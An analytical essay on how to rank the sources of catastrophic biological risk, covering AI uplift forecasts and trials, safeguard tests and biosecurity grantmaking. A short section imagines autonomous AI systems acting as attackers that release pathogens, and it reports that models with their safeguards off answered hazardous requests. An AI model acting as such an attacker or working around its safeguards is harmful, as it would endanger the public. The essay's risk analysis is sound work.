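The main attempt to turn AI capabilities into a probability is the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting biosecurity risks from large language models and the efficacy of safeguards* (2025). The institute asked 46 experts in biology and biosecurity and 22 leading generalist forecasters to estimate the risk of a human-caused epidemic with more than 100,000 deaths in 2028. The median expert estimate was 0.3%, according to the abstract of *Forecasting LLM-Enabled Biorisk and the Efficacy of Safeguards*. It rose to 1.5% if AI gained several capabilities, including matching a top team of virologists on a troubleshooting test.

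*Forecasting Biosecurity Risks from LLMs* reports that, with DNA synthesis screening required by law and safeguards on AI models, the experts' estimates fell back close to where they started. Those lower estimates depend on the safeguards working. When SecureBio tested an early version of GPT-6.2 Astra with its outer filters off, the model refused only 2.1% of requests on one hazardous task. OpenAI then supplied a version that refused all such requests, as versions with full safeguards had done throughout.

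By Moulange's account, the best teams of virologists score about 40% on the virology test, so o3 had already passed them in 2025. Later forecasts nevertheless stayed well below 1.5%. Parry, Williams and colleagues surveyed 30 superforecasters, 30 biosecurity experts and 17 virologists before the laboratory trial's results came out, in *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift from*… The median estimate for 2028 was again 0.3%, even though this question also counted outbreaks that did $1 trillion in damage. After 65 of the 77 learned the results, their median fell to 0.2%. Twenty-six lowered their estimates, nine raised them and 30 left them unchanged.

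Most of them had overestimated the novices. Their median forecast was 12% success without AI and 27% with it. The virologists overestimated the most, at 30% and 40%, and the superforecasters were closest, at 8% and 16%. The sample of virologists is small, but their forecasts are some evidence against Olvera's view that people with hands-on experience understand this risk best.

Parry and colleagues also asked forecasters how a more alarming trial result would change the risk of a human-caused outbreak. If 25% of people with AI succeeded and only 5% of those without it, the median forecast would be 0.7% instead of 0.3%. A fivefold difference in success rates would thus roughly double the risk. The risk rises less than the success rate partly because "human-caused" includes accidents, and presumably also because lack of skill is not the only thing stopping attackers. The forecasters don't expect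 such a result soon. Their median forecast was that 7% of the AI group would succeed if the trial were repeated in 2026, and 11% if it were repeated in 2030.

Snyder-Beattie's percentages include AI's help to human attackers, and these forecasts give a rough idea of how much that help affects his ranking. If AI multiplies the risk from non-state attackers and does not change the risk from other sources, dividing the 80 points he gives non-state attackers by the multiplier gives the shares that would remain without AI.

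| AI multiplies attackers' risk by | Non-state attackers without AI | State programs | Civilian accidents |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 67% | 25% | 8% |
| 5 | 44% | 42% | 14% |
| 7 | 36% | 48% | 16% |

The first multiplier matches the forecasters' reaction to an alarming trial, and the second matches the rise from 0.3% to 1.5%. The third is close to a GovAI estimate that AI might raise the yearly chance of an epidemic started by a lone attacker from 0.15% to 1.0%. All three come from estimates about outbreaks much smaller than the ones Snyder-Beattie has in mind, so the table shows only how sensitive his ranking is to the size of AI's effect. If that effect is more than about fivefold, states would have ranked first without AI. If it is small, terrorists must already be the leading danger for some other reason, such as general progress in biotechnology.

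### Skilled groups and governments

AI companies' safety rules have mostly focused on whether a model could help a novice build a known biological threat. Moulange suspects that the companies chose novices partly because undergraduates are plentiful and cheap to recruit as test subjects. In a 2024 paper, he and his colleagues sorted attackers into five types, from novices to highly capable groups, and predicted that those in the middle would gain most from AI.

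Wiblin, who interviewed him, pictured this as an S-shaped curve in which the chance of success rises with skill. Advice makes little difference to people who would fail or succeed anyway, and helps those in between most. For example, using invented numbers on a standard S-curve, help that raises a moderately skilled group's chance of success from 50% to 73% would raise a beginner's from 0.7% to 1.8% and an elite team's from 99.3% to 99.8%.

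The curve doesn't show who adds most to the total risk, because there are far more beginners. In this example, beginners would account for more of the additional successes if at least about 20 of them tried for every moderately skilled group that did. Moulange's argument is stronger for harder projects, such as building something nobody has made before, where a beginner's chance is close to zero with or without AI.

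The evidence on trained people tends to support his view. He told 80,000 Hours that in Anthropic's own trials, biologists with PhDs did no better with Claude 3.7 Sonnet in early 2025, but much better with Opus 4.5 at the end of that year, almost reaching the company's danger threshold. In a 2026 trial of Claude Mythos Preview, biologists with the model scored 0.64 out of 1 on written plans, compared with 0.37 for those with only the internet, though none of the plans was fully workable. The samples were small, and nobody seems to have published a laboratory trial with experienced biologists. SecureBio similarly judged that GPT-5.5's refusals probably limited what novices could get from it, but that the model might still help experienced people plan.

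Anthropic's disclosures also involve trained people. Its report *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) covers activity that the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026. The users in the biology cases were scientists, and Anthropic couldn't tell whether they meant harm, according to The New York Times' *Anthropic says it blocked possible efforts to build biological weapons*. One wanted help with a grant application for gain-of-function research on a virus, Ortutay (2026) reported in *Anthropic says it blocked misuse of its AI*…

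These cases are weak evidence that AI has made an attack more likely. The radio station WDBO reported that only one of them, a covert attempt to copy a model's abilities, involved Anthropic's newest models. Anthropic described older models such as Claude Opus 4 as "well below the threshold" for meaningfully helping a sophisticated user with dangerous research. A terrorist would also be unlikely to write a grant application. If the research was what it appeared to be, the danger belongs under civilian accidents.

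Moulange puts the chance of an AI-enabled viral pandemic in 2026 at 1–2%, and says the Forecasting Research Institute's experts gave about the same figure. But their 1.5% was conditional on new capabilities and covered every human-caused epidemic above the threshold. His estimate is five to ten times the 0.2% that forecasters gave for 2028 after seeing the trial.

His reasoning about skill also applies to governments. In 2024 he and his coauthors expected AI to add little to the strongest programs, because the Soviet Union could already produce pandemic viruses in the 1980s. Weaker states have more to gain. Moulange says the US State Department's public reports describe North Korea's program as still less advanced than the most sophisticated ones, and that the reports' passage on North Korea has grown longer in recent years. He also worries that AI could help even Russia build a pathogen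 worse than any known one.

If AI helped terrorists and states equally, it wouldn't change how they rank against each other. But AI could make a state's weapons program more dangerous even if the state doesn't want a pandemic, by helping it make a contagious weapon that then escapes by accident.

### More experiments, more accidents

GovAI's *A Biosafety Agenda for AI-Bio Governance* (2026) argues that policymakers have focused too much on deliberate misuse. AI is speeding up biological work and bringing in more people, including hobbyists, newcomers and poorly funded laboratories only partly covered by the usual safety rules. Even if each experiment is as safe as before, more experiments mean more chances for a mistake. GovAI proposes requiring biosafety certification to use the riskiest AI models and setting rules for when automated laboratories should stop and wait for review.

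The number of civilian accidents would have to grow a great deal to change the ranking on its own. If the risk from these accidents doubled and nothing else changed, the 5% share Snyder-Beattie gives them would rise to 9.5%. Reaching 20% would take almost a fivefold increase. GovAI describes accidents as frequent but usually less harmful than misuse.

AI could matter more by changing what well-meaning scientists can make, since Snyder-Beattie assumes that such scientists mostly imitate nature. In September 2025, researchers reported using Evo 2, an AI model trained on DNA, to design complete genomes for viruses that infect bacteria. Moulange says the most unusual differed by about 7% from anything known in nature, and that the new viruses worked better than the best natural ones. These viruses are no threat to people, but they show that legitimate research can now go beyond natural designs.

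Faster progress toward mirror bacteria is the most plausible way for AI to raise the share of risk that comes from accidents, for extinction as well as for smaller disasters. Moulange says people often put mirror bacteria at least ten years away, but that the biologist George Church fears AI could bring them sooner.

### AI systems as attackers

Snyder-Beattie's percentages leave out AI systems that act on their own, which he thinks could outweigh all the human sources combined. If they only equaled the human sources, non-state attackers' share of the total would fall from 80% to 40%.

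The factors that Olvera says make attacks rare would give little protection against an AI system, which can't catch a disease and has no population to vaccinate. A weapon that spreads out of control would therefore harm it less than it would harm a government or a terrorist group. The physical work would still be an obstacle, because the system would need people or automated laboratories to do it, but computer work is less of an obstacle. In SecureBio's tests, a version of GPT-6.2 Astra without safeguards rebuilt published biological AI tools from the scientific papers alone, reaching between 78% and 107% of the original results.

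Moulange is skeptical that a superintelligent AI would silently infect everyone with a pathogen and then kill them all at once. He doesn't rule it out, but he worries more about mirror bacteria. The trials of how much AI helps beginners and biologists can't resolve this disagreement, because they measured what people did with AI, not what an AI system would or could do on its own.

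## From ranking the risks to making grants

A grantmaker who accepts Snyder-Beattie's percentages can't set a budget from them alone, because a large source of risk may be nearly impossible to reduce and a small one cheap to reduce. The value of an extra dollar spent on a source is that source's share of the total risk multiplied by the fraction of its risk the dollar removes.

### Why a risk share is not a budget share

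By Snyder-Beattie's figures, non-state attackers account for 80% of the total risk and civilian accidents for 5%. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the same grant could cut the risk from attackers by 0.1% or the risk from accidents by 2%. Spending it on attackers would remove 0.08 percentage points of the total risk (80 × 0.001), while spending it on accidents would remove 0.10 points (5 × 0.02), so accidents would be the better choice. Since attackers account for 16 times as much risk, money spent on laboratory safety removes more of the total whenever the percentage cut in accident risk is more than 16 times the cut the same money would make in attacker risk.

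Returns also diminish, because the best projects get funded first. A donor should therefore move money between sources of risk until an extra dollar would reduce risk by the same amount in each. If each doubling of spending removes a fixed fraction of a source's original risk, and that fraction is the same for every source, the best budget matches the risk shares of 80%, 15% and 5%. If the fraction is four times as large for civilian accidents as for the other sources, their best share of the budget rises from 5% to 17%.

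Snyder-Beattie replies that measures against non-state attackers may also be among the most tractable, which he calls a nice coincidence. He favors DNA synthesis screening, better safeguards on AI models that can help with biology, and lobbying governments to spend more on intelligence work that finds and disrupts attackers. He ranks these above efforts against state programs, such as verifying compliance with the Biological Weapons Convention, the treaty that bans such weapons.

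He has some support from the experts who forecast that mandatory screening and AI safeguards would offset most of AI's added risk. But a donor can only make a law more likely to pass. He also compares terrorists with state programs, so his argument doesn't show that stopping terrorists is easier than making civilian laboratories safer. He rejects one kind of accident prevention, in which researchers explore something dangerous and publish the result so that others will avoid it. He thinks publishing would usually help attackers more than it protected anyone, with mirror bacteria the big exception. That objection doesn't apply to training laboratory workers or reporting accidents.

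### Where the money goes

The biosecurity program has made more than 140 grants worth over $260 million, according to Coefficient Giving. It expects to give more than $100 million in 2026, about four times its annual average since 2015. In an EA Forum post announcing an open call for projects, Coefficient Giving (2026) said that the problems felt increasingly urgent and that it wanted to "spend more and spend faster".

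Coefficient Giving's *Request for Proposals* (2026) sets out four categories:

- **Transmission suppression** covers protective masks, air filters and disinfectant vapors.
- **Technical safeguards and governance** is mostly about AI and biology. It includes tests of dangerous capabilities, software that detects misuse, and synthesis screening.
- **Policy and advocacy** includes campaigns for screening laws and government mask stockpiles, and work to keep mirror bacteria from being made.
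- **Field-building** pays for fellowships, events and media that bring people into biosecurity.

The call only partly follows Snyder-Beattie's advice on prevention. It centers on screening and AI safeguards, but lists better intelligence gathering among the areas Coefficient Giving is "much less likely to fund". This may be because a foundation has little to offer intelligence agencies, and the call does invite policy work on detecting and disrupting bioterrorists. No category covers everyday safety in civilian laboratories, and the closest is the work on mirror bacteria.

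Past grants are another guide to how funding is divided among the sources of risk. The table below includes every grant of at least $2 million from a list of 25, mostly from 2023 to early 2025, that Open Philanthropy published. It adds three larger grants with their own published records, one of them made under the AI program. The table sorts each grant by the source named in its title or description. Work that would help no matter who started an outbreak goes under "all sources", and general support for organizations that do several kinds of work goes under "cannot be split".

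| Source addressed | Grants | Total | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI misuse | RAND's tests of AI systems | $10.0 million | 15% |
| State programs | None | $0 | 0% |
| Civilian laboratories | None | $0 | 0% |
| All sources | SecureBio's pathogen detection; Exscientia's antiviral research | $5.7 million | 8% |
| Cannot be split | Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security; RAND's biosecurity work; Council on Strategic Risks; Centre for Long-Term Resilience; Bipartisan Commission on Biodefense; SecureBio's general support; Global Shield | $52.6 million | 77% |

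Most of the money can't be assigned to a source of risk. The largest grant in the sample, recorded in Open Philanthropy's *Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security* (2017), was $16 million over three years for general operations and other work. Open Philanthropy gave RAND $14 million to spend at the discretion of its president, Jason Matheny, who chose biosecurity research, policy and training. SecureBio tests AI models and looks for new pathogens in wastewater, so its $4 million in general support could have paid for either.

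The figure for AI misuse could be too high or too low. Longterm Wiki's *RAND — AI Evaluation and Testing* (2026), a copy of the grant record, describes tests for dangerous capabilities in general, so only part of the $10 million may concern biology. But Mueller and Donoughe (2026), in *SecureBio AI*, mention a multi-year Coefficient Giving grant to their team without giving the amount. Counting only the biosecurity program would miss some of this work. According to Longterm Wiki's *SecureBio — AI Benchmark Improvements*, for example, a $37,000 grant to compare AI models with groups of virologists came under the AI program.

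Among Open Philanthropy's smaller grants, those aimed at a single source of risk are very small. It gave $18,550 for a public dashboard of AI models' scores on biology tests, $43,484 for a retreat on the Biological Weapons Convention and $50,400 for open-source articles on biosafety.

These records can't show whether spending follows the 80/15/5 split, but they give some support to the complaint that laboratory safety is underfunded. GovAI makes a version of that complaint about policymakers, and forum critics make it about effective altruists' record on gain-of-function research. Snyder-Beattie gives civilian accidents only 5%, but 5% of $100 million a year would still be $5 million, about 100 times the biosafety grant.

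His best defense is the work on mirror bacteria. Coefficient Giving has supported the Mirror Biology Dialogues Fund, which brings scientists together to keep anyone from making these bacteria, though the fund isn't in the list of 25. If he is right that no other well-intentioned project could cause a catastrophe, this is the most important accident prevention for avoiding extinction. Someone more worried about a leak that kills ten million people would find very little in these grants to prevent one.

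Work to counter state programs receives even less funding relative to their share of the risk, which is three times that of civilian accidents. Synthesis screening and AI safeguards would probably do little to stop a government that can make its own DNA and run its own AI models. To address the risk from states, Coefficient Giving relies almost entirely on defenses that start working after a pathogen is released.

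### Defenses that work against any pathogen

Snyder-Beattie describes those defenses in *The Four Pillars*, a plan based largely on research by his colleagues Adin Richards and Damon Binder. Preparing a vaccine or drug for every known threat would work well against natural outbreaks, he argues, but a determined attacker could choose something that wasn't on the list. Mirror bacteria would probably have been left off. But every pathogen has to enter a body to harm it, and has to spread widely to cause a catastrophe.

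The first pillar is protective equipment, especially the elastomeric respirator, a reusable rubber-like mask with replaceable filters. A typical one lets in less than 1% of airborne particles. If it also filters exhaled air, the air passing between two wearers is filtered twice, so at most 1% of 1% of particles, or one in 10,000, gets through. The masks cost about $20 to $80, and the filters can last six months.

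The aim is to get masks within 24 hours to critical workers, such as those who run power plants and water systems. Estimates of how many Americans would need one range from 12 million to 45 million. Snyder-Beattie thinks 30 million could be stockpiled for under $500 million by the end of 2027. That is less than $17 a mask, so his estimate depends on prices falling, although some manufacturers abroad already claim to make them for under $5. The US government bought about 2.7 million masks in 2023 and 2024.

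The second pillar, which Snyder-Beattie calls biohardening, would make homes and workplaces safe enough for people to take their masks off. Options include filters, ultraviolet light and triethylene glycol, an industrial chemical that seems to kill airborne microbes at levels people can safely breathe. The most speculative version is a guide that would let ordinary people use household or stockpiled materials to convert a building within two weeks, so that at most one in 1,000 microbes got in. He estimates that developing the guide would cost $5–10 million a year.

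Detection, the third pillar, is for pathogens that spread before anyone feels ill, as HIV did for decades. Metagenomic sequencing reads all the genetic material in a sample, such as wastewater, so nobody has to decide in advance what to look for. The target is to recognize a new pathogen a month before most people are infected. If infections double every three days, they grow about a thousandfold in 30 days, so the system would have to detect the pathogen by the time about 0.1% of people had been infected. Snyder-Beattie estimates the cost at less than $100 million a year.

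The fourth pillar is developing drugs and vaccines quickly once scientists have identified the threat. He gives it lower priority because much of that work can wait until the crisis, when money and information would be plentiful, whereas masks have to exist beforehand.

80,000 Hours reports that Snyder-Beattie's team believes the plan could cut the worst risks by at least half. The first three pillars are supposed to cost less than $1 billion. If they achieved that reduction, each $100 million would remove about 5 points of risk on average, as much as eliminating civilian accidents altogether. The estimate comes from the people promoting the plan, and nobody has tested the defenses together at this scale. A general defense is still attractive because it would reduce the risk from every source. Cutting every source by 0.1% removes 0.10 points even if Snyder-Beattie has the shares badly wrong,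 and that matches the 2% cut in civilian accidents in the earlier example.

The plan doesn't completely avoid the choice between AI misuse and laboratory accidents, because the two may cause different kinds of disaster. It relies on people wearing their masks properly because infection would mean near-certain death. If a laboratory leaked a flu that killed 1% of those infected, many people might not bother, as COVID-19 suggests. Mirror bacteria could also spread from soil and dust, so people outdoors would have only their own masks to protect them, without the second layer of filtering that an infected person's mask provides. The plan is therefore best suited to an extremely deadly pathogen that spreads from person to person, which is closer to what a skilled attacker would choose than to what a flu laboratory would leak.

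Coefficient Giving doesn't treat all four pillars equally either. In its 2026 call, sequencing-based detection, germicidal ultraviolet light and medical countermeasures are outside the core priorities. Other funders may cover some of this work. The OpenAI Foundation, the nonprofit that owns about a quarter of OpenAI, gave SecureBio $17.2 million for detection in 2026. 80,000 Hours says the US federal budget for that year also included money for a national detection system.

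Masks would cost much more. Blueprint Biosecurity, a nonprofit that Coefficient Giving funds, estimated that stockpiling respirators for essential workers worldwide would cost about $50 billion over 20 years. If Coefficient Giving spent its entire 2026 budget on this every year for those 20 years, it would cover about 4% of the cost. The plan needs governments, so funding policy advocacy matters as much to it as funding equipment.

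Even a successful defense would begin after people had been infected, and many would die. The defense might deter some attackers, because a weapon is less useful against a protected population, but it wouldn't prevent accidents. Preventing laboratory leaks still requires someone to improve training, report near misses and decide which experiments are too dangerous to run. Those measures would save lives mainly in pandemics too small to threaten civilization, which may explain why a funder focused on preventing extinction leaves them to others.

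### How other advisers choose

Founders Pledge, a charity that advises entrepreneurs on their giving, reached similar conclusions in a guide to global catastrophic biological risks that draws on interviews from 2023. It argues that the worst pandemics would be disproportionately harmful and are disproportionately neglected, so donors should prepare in case prevention fails. Like Snyder-Beattie, it prefers measures that work against any threat, which donors can discuss openly without drawing attention to particular weaknesses. The guide includes a checklist to help grantmakers spot projects that might spread dangerous information or make rival governments feel threatened.

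This agreement is weaker evidence than it appears. The guide's author, Christian Ruhl, now works on Coefficient Giving's biosecurity team, and Snyder-Beattie was one of the guide's two outside reviewers. The interviewees included Matheny of RAND and Tom Inglesby of the Johns Hopkins center, whose organizations received the two largest grants in the table. Still, anyone can check the argument for general defenses, regardless of who first made it.

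On the broader question of whether to work on pandemics at all, 80,000 Hours judges them "somewhat less pressing" than the risks from advanced AI, though probably not massively so. It thinks AI is more likely to cause an existential catastrophe, and biosecurity is less neglected. However, biosecurity has better-established science, more agreement about what to do and several measures that are very likely to help.

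Snyder-Beattie compares AI and biology much as one would compare sources of risk within biology. He told Wiblin that someone who puts the chance of extinction from AI at 30% and from biology at 1–3% could still reasonably choose biology if it were tractable and neglected enough. With those numbers, a dollar spent on biology would have to remove 10 to 30 times as large a fraction of its risk as a dollar spent on AI to reduce the chance of extinction by the same amount. He says fewer than 100 people work full-time on strategies for the worst biological cases.

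That is consistent with 80,000 Hours' view that biosecurity is less neglected than AI safety. 80,000 Hours is referring to the whole field, including a US biodefense budget of about $27 billion in 2026. Very little of that money goes to the disasters Snyder-Beattie worries about, so work on them can be highly neglected even though biosecurity as a whole is well funded.

### Who pays for the evidence

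Estimates of the fraction of risk that a dollar removes depend on research, and critics argue that one funder has paid for too much of it. The best-known version of this criticism is *Propaganda or Science* (2023), an essay on the forum LessWrong by the pseudonymous writer 1a3orn, who followed every biology-related citation in a GovAI paper arguing that some future AI models would be too dangerous to release openly. Many led back to a single experiment in which students used chatbots to look for information about causing a pandemic. The experiment had no comparison group using only the internet, so it couldn't show that the chatbots made any difference.

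1a3orn then looked up who had funded the papers. Open Philanthropy had given about $1.4 million to SecureBio, where two of the experiment's authors worked, and at least $5 million to GovAI. Other papers in the chain also came from publishers or authors it had funded. 1a3orn suggested that Open Philanthropy had either meant well and funded badly designed studies by accident, or had got the citations it wanted for a policy it already favored.

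Several people with inside knowledge replied. A co-author of SecureBio's second study, which also lacked a comparison group, agreed that one would have made the study much more rigorous and that it hadn't shown a significant increase in risk from existing open models. The co-author still expected future models to be dangerous. An employee of another funded organization knew of only one case in which Open Philanthropy had asked for research on a particular question, and it was unrelated to biology. The employee thought that grantees generally had a lot of freedom. Smith pointed out that Open Philanthropy had also funded work arguing that AI was not an important contributor to biological risk.

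Smith's example is evidence against the idea that the funder was paying for a particular conclusion. But all these replies may not rule out a subtler bias, because a funder that believes AI is dangerous doesn't have to tell anyone what to find if it mostly supports people who already agree. Another SecureBio employee, commenting on *Propaganda or Science*, added that researchers often hold evidence they consider too dangerous to publish. 1a3orn answered that anyone who wants laws based on secret evidence should be above reproach in their reasoning and funding, and should pay trusted critics to work with them.

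The research has improved since 2023. The large laboratory trial with novices had the internet-only comparison group that 1a3orn wanted, and its results show that researchers in this field can publish findings that weaken the case for concern. The 2026 call is more mixed. It invites studies of whether particular biological datasets really limit what AI can do, and the answer could go either way. But it also asks for "rule-in" evaluations, which are tests meant to show that a model is dangerous. A negative result on such a test is much less informative than a positive one.

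Coefficient Giving is also no longer the only major source of money. Mueller and Donoughe say their team's funders include AI companies that license SecureBio's tests, an industry group, and US and European government bodies. Frontier Model Forum's *Announcement of New AI Safety Fund Grantees* lists several other biology projects, and OpenAI committed $1 million to grants for biological safeguards, according to Scientific American.

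Money from AI companies creates the opposite conflict of interest, because those companies benefit from reassuring results. SecureBio has separate leadership and budgets for its AI and detection work. Its staff also point out that they published serious criticism of GPT-5.5's safeguards in April 2026, while the OpenAI Foundation was still deciding on the $17.2 million grant. That is a good sign, although one of them acknowledged that the more likely problem is evaluators gradually becoming more generous without anyone asking them to.

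Research on laboratory accidents has no comparable group of funders in these records. AI companies pay to have their models tested, and Coefficient Giving pays for more tests. Estimates of how often pathogens escape from laboratories, by contrast, rely on a handful of infections and incomplete reporting. A funder that attributes a small share of the risk to accidents has little reason to pay for better data on them, and is unlikely to change its estimate without that data.
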